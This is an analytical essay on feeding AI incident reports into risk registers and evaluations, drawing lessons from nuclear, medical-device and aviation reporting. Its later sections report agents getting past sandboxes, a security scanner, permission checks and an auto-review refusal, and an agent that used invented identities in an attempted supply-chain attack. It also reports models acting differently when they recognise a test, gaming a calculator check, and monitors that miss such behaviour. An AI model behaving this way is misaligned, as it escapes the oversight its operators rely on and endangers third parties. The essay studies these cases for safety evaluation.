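The figure of 6 in 1,000 is very imprecise because nobody knew how large the cavity had been a year before its discovery. The NRC relied on experts' estimates and simulated many ways the damage could have grown. Under the assumptions it considered realistic, its estimates ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Even the bottom of this range is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification didn't depend on the exact number. A developer with very uncertain inputs could likewise check whether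 its own ratings stay the same across realistic assumptions.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to collect information about a device after selling it and to revisit its risk file in light of that information. AI laws mostly lack this kind of assessment duty.

Suppose a company's file lists the rate of battery failure in a drug pump as 1 in 10,000 per year of use. Hospitals then report six failures in 20,000 pump-years, which is 3 in 10,000. The company must review the file and decide whether the higher rate is still acceptable, even if no patient was harmed. At the invented coding company, the same rule would require the owner of entry 27 to reconsider its likelihood rating once support staff had confirmed six deletions. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring this for the most capable AI models.

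American manufacturers must also report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers under mandatory requirements. The FDA can therefore learn of a fault without waiting for the company to publish it. However, most of the evidence still comes from manufacturers, which must first judge whether an event is reportable. As with reports about AI, calculating a failure rate also requires the number of devices in use.

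### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

America's Aviation Safety Reporting System sends pilots' reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, because pilots have little reason to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them. A pilot who turns onto the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time, for example, may be the only person who knows how it happened.

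NASA removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA may not use them in enforcement action, which gives pilots limited immunity. NASA also regularly issues feedback about hazards, so other crews can learn of a confusing runway sign, for example, before they encounter it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some containing information that the authorities couldn't get elsewhere. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

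The railways copied this model with much less success. NASA runs a similar system for the Federal Railroad Administration. Although the system has an independent recipient and promises confidentiality, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI incidents also occur in many industries, whereas a near-collision between aircraft is clearly an aviation matter. A close relationship between regulator and industry has helped in aviation, but it could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

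Part of aviation's reporting model already exists for AI. The federal practices of October 2026 invite developers to send voluntary reports to NIST, which, like NASA, has no power to punish those who report. But NIST can't promise that other authorities won't use a report, and most legal safe harbours for AI reports are still proposals.

Even a successful AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would serve a different purpose from the NRC's programme. A pilot's account can reveal a hazard nobody had thought of, or explain why a procedure fails, but it doesn't supply a probability. In a risk register, such reports would mostly improve the description of the risk and the response.

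### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices.

| Dimension | Options | Experience elsewhere | Suggestion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine deters reports | Consider a separate system for each goal |
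| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, staff, companies, governments | The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff | Provide several channels and pass information between them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Few systems accept both safety and rights reports | Send each type to people who can handle it |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | In one hospital study, under 1% of reported incidents caused major harm | Accept near misses |
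| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Vague duties let companies avoid reporting | Define severe incidents precisely and add voluntary channels |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear reprisals even in anonymous systems | Offer individuals anonymity in some systems |
| Action after the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Twenty-two federal agencies impose at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of them duplicates | Agree on common formats |

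Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that the wording of reporting rules matters. Some American states exempted companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Car makers also exploited unclear rules on safety defects. One company told the regulator that a problem was unrelated to safety, then recalled its cars for that problem.

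Incident reports can also fail to reach the developer because users send them to someone else. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A person who uses an AI model through another company's app will probably complain to that company, and the model's developer may not hear about the problem unless its contract requires the company to pass reports on.

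A voluntary system can record most incidents if it has enough reporting channels. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems, far above the capture rates researchers have found in hospitals. But a bird strike is easier to recognise than most harm from medical care.

The seven dimensions don't include whether anyone uses a report to revise a risk estimate. "Action after the report" comes closest, but a company could share a report, disclose it and pass an audit while leaving the likelihood in its risk register unchanged. Wei and Heim acknowledge that the steps after reporting, including investigation and analysis, are still immature in AI. The NRC's programme is a useful supplement because it covers those steps.

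### How well the nuclear comparison holds up

The most obvious objection to applying the NRC's approach to AI is that the NRC has a detailed model of how accidents unfold at each plant, and nobody has one for a frontier AI system. Engineers know which pumps a reactor needs after a pipe breaks, but nobody has mapped in similar detail what follows when an agent finds a way onto the internet.

The nuclear models were weaker than this contrast suggests, though. A 1975 study put the chance of a clogged sump at one in a million, with hardly any explanation. The study found that changing the number a hundredfold made no difference to its results, and later models used 5 in 100,000. The figure the NRC eventually used for a large break at Davis-Besse was 200,000 times the 1975 estimate. A study published in August 2002 had already concluded that clogged sumps could raise the total risk of core damage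 at many American plants tenfold or more, before allowing for recovery by the operators.

This history supports the case that Campos and colleagues, among others, make for building risk models for AI, even though the numbers are hard to establish. A developer that calls a risk "low" has already made an unwritten judgement about those numbers. If the model is written down, even crudely, an incident can show that a particular number is wrong. The NRC uses real events to correct its plant models in this way, and treats doing so as one of its programme's purposes.

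The hypothetical coding company could start with a three-step model. The agent issues a command to delete the user's home folder, the approval step fails to stop it, and the user has no backup. Suppose the approval step stops nine in ten such commands and 40% of users have no backup. The chance that a command leads to permanent loss is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%.

Suppose a company receives two near-miss reports on the same day. In the first, the approval step blocked the command. In the second, a faulty update had switched off the approval step, and the user recovered her files from a backup. Without the approval step, the chance of permanent loss was 40%, ten times the usual figure. A simple count would miss this difference because neither user lost anything permanently. The company should prioritize the second report and find out how many other customers received the update.

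Another objection is that AI models change too quickly. A plant may run the same type of backup generator for decades, while developers replace frontier models within months. Even related models can behave quite differently, as OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra during training suggests. An analysis that took almost three years, like the one at Davis-Besse, would describe a model that few people still used.

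Most analyses needn't take that long. The NRC finished its work on the Waterford fire 104 days after the event, and it expects to have the rough estimates it uses to choose an inspection response within several days. Parts of an AI risk model can also be reused when the developer releases a new AI model, because approval steps, sandboxes, monitors and customers' backup habits may stay much the same. The developer would mainly need to re-estimate how often the new model issues a dangerous command.

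A more serious difficulty is that agents, unlike debris that gets into a pump, can look for ways around a safeguard. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of the repairs in early July, so an analyst who treated the repaired barrier as an independent safeguard with a fixed failure rate would have been far too optimistic. Plant models can allow for one cause that disables several pieces of equipment. In a risk model for AI, analysts would also have to assume that an agent that has defeated one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next. There is no good evidence yet on how much more likely.

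The NRC also has authority over nuclear plants' risk estimates that no body has over AI developers' estimates. It receives event reports by law, keeps its own model of each plant and recalculates the risk itself. In 1998, its commissioners directed that this work remain independent of licensing. The EU and California leave the equivalent work to AI developers. Embedded evaluators could make independent calculations if they had the incident log, but unlike the NRC's analysts, they would depend on the developer's invitation.

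Absolute risk estimates are least trustworthy for the most severe risks. If the coding company predicts four permanent losses for every 100 dangerous commands, it can check that prediction against what happens over the next few months. The NRC can't check its core damage estimates this way because core damage is so rare, and the same would be true of estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI. These estimates are more useful for deciding which of this year's events came closest to disaster than for stating how likely a disaster is.

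## What including reports would change in an evaluation's result

An evaluator who takes incident reports into account may revise an estimate of how often a model does something, change a conclusion about what it can do, or discover a risk that no test covers. Ziosi and colleagues list combining incident reports with evaluations as an open problem. The arithmetic is simple, though, and invented numbers can illustrate it, since developers rarely publish real ones.

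### Behaviour too rare for the tests

Suppose an evaluator runs a coding agent 1,000 times on ordinary tasks and it never deletes files outside the project folder. The true rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so statisticians put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the general rule for surgery: if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit is 3/n, provided n is above 30.

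This is a weak guarantee for a popular product. If customers use the agent 10 million times, the clean test result is compatible with anything from no deletions to 30,000, which is a rate of 0.3%.

Suppose the developer has 40 verified reports of such deletions from those 10 million uses, and its reporting system captures 5% of cases. That implies an estimated 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 deletions, a rate of 0.008%. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would produce no deletions 92% of the time. The test results are consistent with the reports, but only the reports reveal the 800 deletions. If each deletion destroys $4,000 of work, as in entry 27, the damage comes to $3.2 million.

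The answer depends heavily on the capture rate, which ranged from 1% to 35% in the hospital studies. The table shows the same calculation for three invented rates.

| Capture rate | Estimated deletions | Rate per use | Chance that 1,000 test runs show none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 0.04% | 67% | 7,500 |
| 5% | 800 | 0.008% | 92% | 37,500 |
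| 50% | 80 | 0.0008% | 99% | 375,000 |

Chance variation in the number of reports matters much less. If the capture rate is exactly 5%, a count of 40 is compatible with roughly 570 to 1,090 deletions, a twofold range, compared with a fiftyfold range across the table. A developer in this position would learn more from measuring its capture rate than from collecting another 40 reports.

Including reports can reassure a risk owner as well as alarm her, even if the company can't measure the capture rate. The company can instead work out how low the rate would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it accepts up to one deletion per 1,000 uses, or 10,000 in 10 million. The tests can't show that the agent meets this limit, because they only rule out rates above three per 1,000. Forty reports would mean more than 10,000 deletions only if the capture rate were below 0.4%. If the company has good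 reason to think that users report at least one deletion in 100, it can conclude that there were at most 4,000 deletions, which is within the limit.

Rare failures can also be measured by running more tests, but the number needed quickly becomes very large. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, measuring a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes around 10 million independent runs.

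The 3/n rule also assumes that test runs resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rate in real use could exceed 0.3% even after 1,000 clean runs. But evaluators often choose harder cases than customers do, and a clean result on those is more reassuring.

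### One event against a finding of "below threshold"

A developer that places a model below a capability threshold is often claiming that the model can't do something. Suppose its evaluators find that a model can't discover and exploit an unknown weakness in widely used software. If a security researcher then gets the model to do so, and the developer's staff confirm from the logs that the model did the work, the finding was wrong, at least under the researcher's conditions, even if many tests supported it.

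Evaluations can easily miss a capability because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open-weight models. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. These percentages don't transfer to frontier models, but they show how a report can be genuine even though the developer's own tests found nothing.

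One event may still not meet the threshold. If the threshold is a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, a single success suggests that the evaluators underestimated the model, but doesn't show that it would reach 60%. The sensible response is to repeat the evaluation with the researcher's tools and prompts.

Staff should also be careful about dismissing a report because they can't reproduce it. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. Staff should start from the researcher's exact wording, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

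Most reports arrive unverified, so an evaluator has to judge how much to believe them, and can use Bayes' rule to do so. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a certain capability, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is ten times as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

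Doubtful reports have smaller ratios because they would often arrive even if the model lacked the capability. A user may have done the hard part themselves, misread the output or faked a screenshot. The figures below are invented and all start from 10%.

| Kind of report | Chance of receiving one if the capability is present | Chance if it is absent | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
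| Staff reproduced the result | 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Detailed, with a partial log | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| Plausible, with no log | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Anonymous post | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |

The absence of reports is much weaker evidence than a report. With the figures in the second row, the chance of receiving no such report is 80% if the capability is present and 98% if it is absent. The ratio of these chances is 0.82, which lowers the probability that the capability is present from 10% to about 8%. A report would have raised it by 43 percentage points.

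The absence of reports is informative only if a report would almost certainly have arrived had the capability been present. If the chance of a report in that case were 95%, receiving none would cut the probability that the capability is present from 10% to about 0.6%. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries: if 99% of a city's residents have answered and nobody reports one, burglary is at least rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

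Incident reports are probably less useful to AI developers for the capabilities they fear most, because someone who gets real help with a biological weapon won't report it.

### Risks without a test

If nobody tests for a behaviour, the evaluation gives no estimate of it, not even an upper limit. A single report can be enough reason to add the risk to the register and start work on a test.

User reports are particularly useful here because they come from deployed products with their actual settings. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and address how people deploy them less systematically. A missing sandbox or a badly connected tool could therefore go untested until a customer runs into it.

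Some behaviour is hard for users to see. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A user who got the right answer would have had little reason to complain. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

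Reports are also a poor guide to which new risks matter most, because people report striking cases more often and databases only include incidents that have already happened.

### Forecasting from small tests

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, proposes a way to estimate rare failures before release. A query can be risky even if the model answers it safely the first time, so the method uses the query's elicitation probability, which is the share of responses that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered that query repeatedly.

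The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the kind of use the developer expects.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that these scores will rise in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases.
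4. Fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of triggering the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the converted scale means it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million, although the evaluator has never measured a risk above one in 10,000.

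Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. An error of up to tenfold is too large for estimating the cost of an incident but may be small enough for deciding whether to expect one.

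The risk can also build up across many queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The method can't discover a missing category of risk, because the evaluator has to know which behaviour to look for. It also assumes that the test queries resemble later ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the trend to continue to the billions of queries that deployed models receive, but checking this would have been prohibitively expensive.

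Evaluators can therefore use reports and forecasts to correct each other. They can use a customer's report to choose which behaviour to forecast, and later compare the forecast with the number of incidents estimated from reports. If they had predicted 80 deletions but estimated 800 from the reports, customers might be using the agent in riskier ways than the tests assumed, or the capture rate might be 50% instead of the 5% used in the estimate.

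### Later methods

Researchers have since developed more direct ways to measure rare failures. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then correct for how much more likely that version is to give each harmful answer. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models.

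Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that requires only a model's ordinary interface. They split a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, an evaluator could find the most extreme 10% of responses, search near the prompts that caused them for the most extreme 10% of those, and repeat this for four rounds in total. The final group would represent the most extreme one in 10,000 responses (0.1⁴). They used this approach to study excessively long and repetitive answers. Because they generate the prompts artificially, they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method can help a developer compare two models, but it couldn't check the estimate of 800 deletions.

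Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring real use before release. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader counts unwanted behaviour in those responses and, after release, in real conversations. Their predictions for three releases generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured.

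Some errors were much larger. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. They trace most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also acknowledge that the method can't predict very rare events. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

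*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to train agents whose worst failures the method of Jones and colleagues can predict more accurately, rather than change the forecasting method. These agents wouldn't necessarily be safer, but their developers would have less need to learn about failures from customers.

### When reports change nothing or mislead

Sometimes a report doesn't change the rating because the developer already treats the threshold as crossed. For example, if the developer has applied its strictest safeguards and is 99% sure that a model has a dangerous hacking capability, a report with a likelihood ratio of ten only raises its confidence to 99.9%. The same report could still show that a safeguard had failed, so the owner should check it for that.

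Reports about an older model are harder to judge. A new model can usually do what its predecessor could, so evidence of capability often carries over. Propensity is less stable. In the OpenAI study, the rate of unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 11 of 20 categories. Even so, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well overall as the simulation did. The old model's reports therefore provide a reasonable starting estimate, which the developer should replace once it has data on the new model.

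Changes in safeguards can matter more than changes in the model. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could cut one kind of attack more than a hundredfold. Suppose 30 of the 40 deletion reports came from customers whose software lacked an approval step that everyone now has. At a 5% capture rate, the other ten reports correspond to 200 deletions, which is a better basis for the current rating than the 800 estimated from all 40.

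Publicity can increase reports even if incidents are no more common. When television in New Zealand covered a switch between brands of a drug, adverse reaction reports rose from an average of six a month to 79, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* found a similar pattern with a diabetes and weight-loss drug. Reports of panic attacks rose from 6.7 to 42.0 per 10,000 adverse event reports for the drug after a European safety review and growing public attention. The rise was larger than for two comparison drugs, but its timing suggested that people had become more likely to report panic attacks, not that the drug was causing more.

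If a widely shared complaint raised the coding company's capture rate from 5% to 25%, the company would receive 200 reports instead of 40 from the same 800 deletions. An analyst who kept using 5% would then estimate 4,000 deletions. The company therefore needs a capture rate measured over the same period as the reports.

A change in who uses a product can also look like a change in its safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of certain painkillers that can appear to cause stomach or intestinal bleeding because doctors tend to prescribe them to patients already at risk of it. Customers might likewise give a new agent their largest and messiest projects because it is more capable. They would then report more deleted files, even if the new agent were no more likely than the old one to delete files by mistake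 on the same task.

Counting one event twice distorts both calculations. If a customer and an automated monitor each report the same 20 deletions, the 40 records describe only 20 events, and the estimate should be 400 rather than 800. In the Bayesian example, two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise the probability from 10% to 92%. If both describe the same event and rest on the same evidence, the probability should rise only to 53%, as it would with one report.

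The starting estimate can also hide double counting. Suppose an evaluator chose 10% partly because she had heard about the incident. If she then reads the formal report and updates to 53%, she is using the same evidence again. To prevent this, she could note which incidents influenced her starting estimate.

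## What happened when incidents were turned into tests

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have turned several incidents into tests, and OpenAI has also turned errors reported by its users into tests. Some of these tests have results for models released before and after the event, and the newer model usually does better. These comparisons are the closest evidence to an experiment on what incident reports add to an evaluation, but they aren't experiments, because the models differ in many ways besides what the developer learned from the incident.

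### Users' complaints as test cases

The clearest use of customers' reports is a test for factual errors described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI built the test from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and counts how often the answers contain any error and how often they repeat the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Counting both is sensible because a model trained on the flagged conversations might avoid those mistakes while making others, which the overall count would show.

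OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy after the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and that October it added tests for mental health and emotional reliance. In the current version, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and tries to draw out bad responses. OpenAI scores all of the model's messages, whereas its standard tests score only the last one. Scoring every message suits the GPT-4o failure because flattery can build up over a conversation. Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

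These results don't measure how much ChatGPT has improved since April 2025. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, and warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable. OpenAI would have to run the flattering version of GPT-4o through today's tests to measure the change.

Tests built from past failures also tend to make the next model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 10,000 prompts badly, purely by chance, and testers keep the 500 prompts on which it failed. If they run the same model again, it will fail on about 25 of them. Its failure rate falls from 100% to 5%, although the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one removes this error, but some bias remains if the prompts exploit weaknesses peculiar to the old model. OpenAI acknowledges this for its jailbreak tests.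 It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score poorly because attackers had designed the prompts to get past earlier models.

### Replaying a model's misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents that occurred when staff tried the long-running model that had disproved a geometry conjecture. OpenAI told the model to post the results of a training exercise only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the exercise's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. On another task, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

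OpenAI paused access and made several changes at once. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions during long jobs, gave users more control, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on.

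The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one, the model started a second agent with its permission checks off, which the task didn't require. In another, it explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach some belonging to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

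"Low severity" seems too low a rating for the last of these, because only the timeout prevented the damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts would ask how likely serious harm was, given what had already gone wrong. A risk owner who did the same might rate that command as much more severe than the other two.

OpenAI also reports no counts for the replay, so readers can't calculate what share of the actions the monitor caught. It warns that the model may not repeat an action in a replay, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay that turns up nothing might mean only that the model didn't try anything that time.

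The blogger thezvi objects that the safeguards mostly catch attempts and leave the model as inclined to make them as before. He also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system detected the misbehaviour only afterwards. The first objection matters for a risk register, which records risk before and after mitigation in separate fields. A better monitor lowers the residual risk, but the likelihood before mitigation should fall only if the model attempts fewer unwanted actions.

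OpenAI says that improving results on the incident-based tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production", and that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This is the most direct statement from any developer that such tests work. But OpenAI gives no figures to support it, and it introduced the retraining, the monitor and the tests together, so nobody can tell how much the tests contributed.

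OpenAI also applied the lessons mainly in the setting where it had learned them. It published this account on 20 July. Its automated monitors had not covered the evaluation from which other agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

### The tests that followed the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents had been taking. In each task, the model must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model has no permission to attack. Reaching this "honeypot" takes about as much skill as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks, so a model that keeps failing at the assigned task has an easier alternative.

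GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its highest reasoning effort and without the safeguards that customers' versions have, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs.

In a correction to the card on 9 September, OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, the result is evidence that Astra's training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI adds that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks, so a score of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

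Other measurements draw on the way the agents had organised themselves on a message board.

| Behaviour measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Considers in its reasoning whether other agents are present and reachable, during the same tasks | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engages with a planted message board during a browsing task | 84% | 27% |
| Follows improper instructions on that board | 52% | 0% |

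The message-board figures need more caution than the honeypot figures because OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to draw out the unwanted behaviour. If it based those revisions mainly on Sol's behaviour, the test would target Sol's weaknesses, which Astra might not share.

Evaluators also used the break-in to decide what to test. The agents at Hugging Face had been stuck on tasks that were very hard or impossible, and several of OpenAI's new tests put the model in a similar position. In one, Codex's auto-review has just refused one of the model's actions. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In another, the model hits a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training had finished.

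### Tests drawn from ordinary traffic

A developer can also build tests from everything users do, whether or not anyone complained. In their study of past ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues compared this approach with using "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave and so are close to a library of incidents.

They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation, which used a random sample of recent conversations, correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. The challenging prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, but the result fits the way evaluators choose such prompts. Prompts based on known failures can show whether a new model repeats those failures, but they give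 little information about how often it will misbehave across everything else that customers ask.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses in advance and found some support for the claim that simulation estimates rates better than challenging prompts do (p = 0.047). Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates had moved a lot, compared with three of the nine where they hadn't. This is a reasonable trade for a developer, which most needs a warning when rates are about to change. However, the team updated its method after GPT-5.4 had come out, though before looking at the results it was trying to predict.

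OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, though OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own release and compared the results with its actual responses. This traced the worst errors to the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

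Agents are harder to simulate because they run commands that change files and contact other systems. OpenAI uses a second AI model to simulate those systems. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the second model access to the original session, the code from that time and a store of past responses. Perfect imitation would produce 50%.

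Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. Users of GPT-5.6 complained about this kind of action in July. The overall fall is encouraging, but flags for searching for login credentials became more common.

Part of the fall could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misaligned actions. OpenAI identified misalignment by having the monitor judge the model's written reasoning, and in the company's own tests Astra's reasoning was shorter and revealed less than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 37% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about the same. A gap that wide seems unlikely for blatant acts like deleting data, because a monitor can usually recognise them from the commands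 alone. A smaller gap is quite plausible, and the real improvement would then be less than half.

### An incident at the UK institute, and its simulation

AISI tests the hacking skills of frontier models in simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

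In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

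Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, however, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and reused. A single bad run may therefore have caused others, so the 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions when starting fresh.

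AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave the wider internet alone. OpenAI notes that the prompt did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The programmer and blogger Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising given the open internet access and disabled filters.

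AISI then built a simulation of this kind of situation and ran it on Astra before release. Other AI models simulated the internet and its users, so no real person or system was at risk. In the simulation, the agent faces a difficult hacking test, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's card for Astra, the evaluation was based on "recently observed cases" of models carrying out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. AISI's own July case is very likely one of them, given the close match in set-up and behaviour, but the card doesn't name it.

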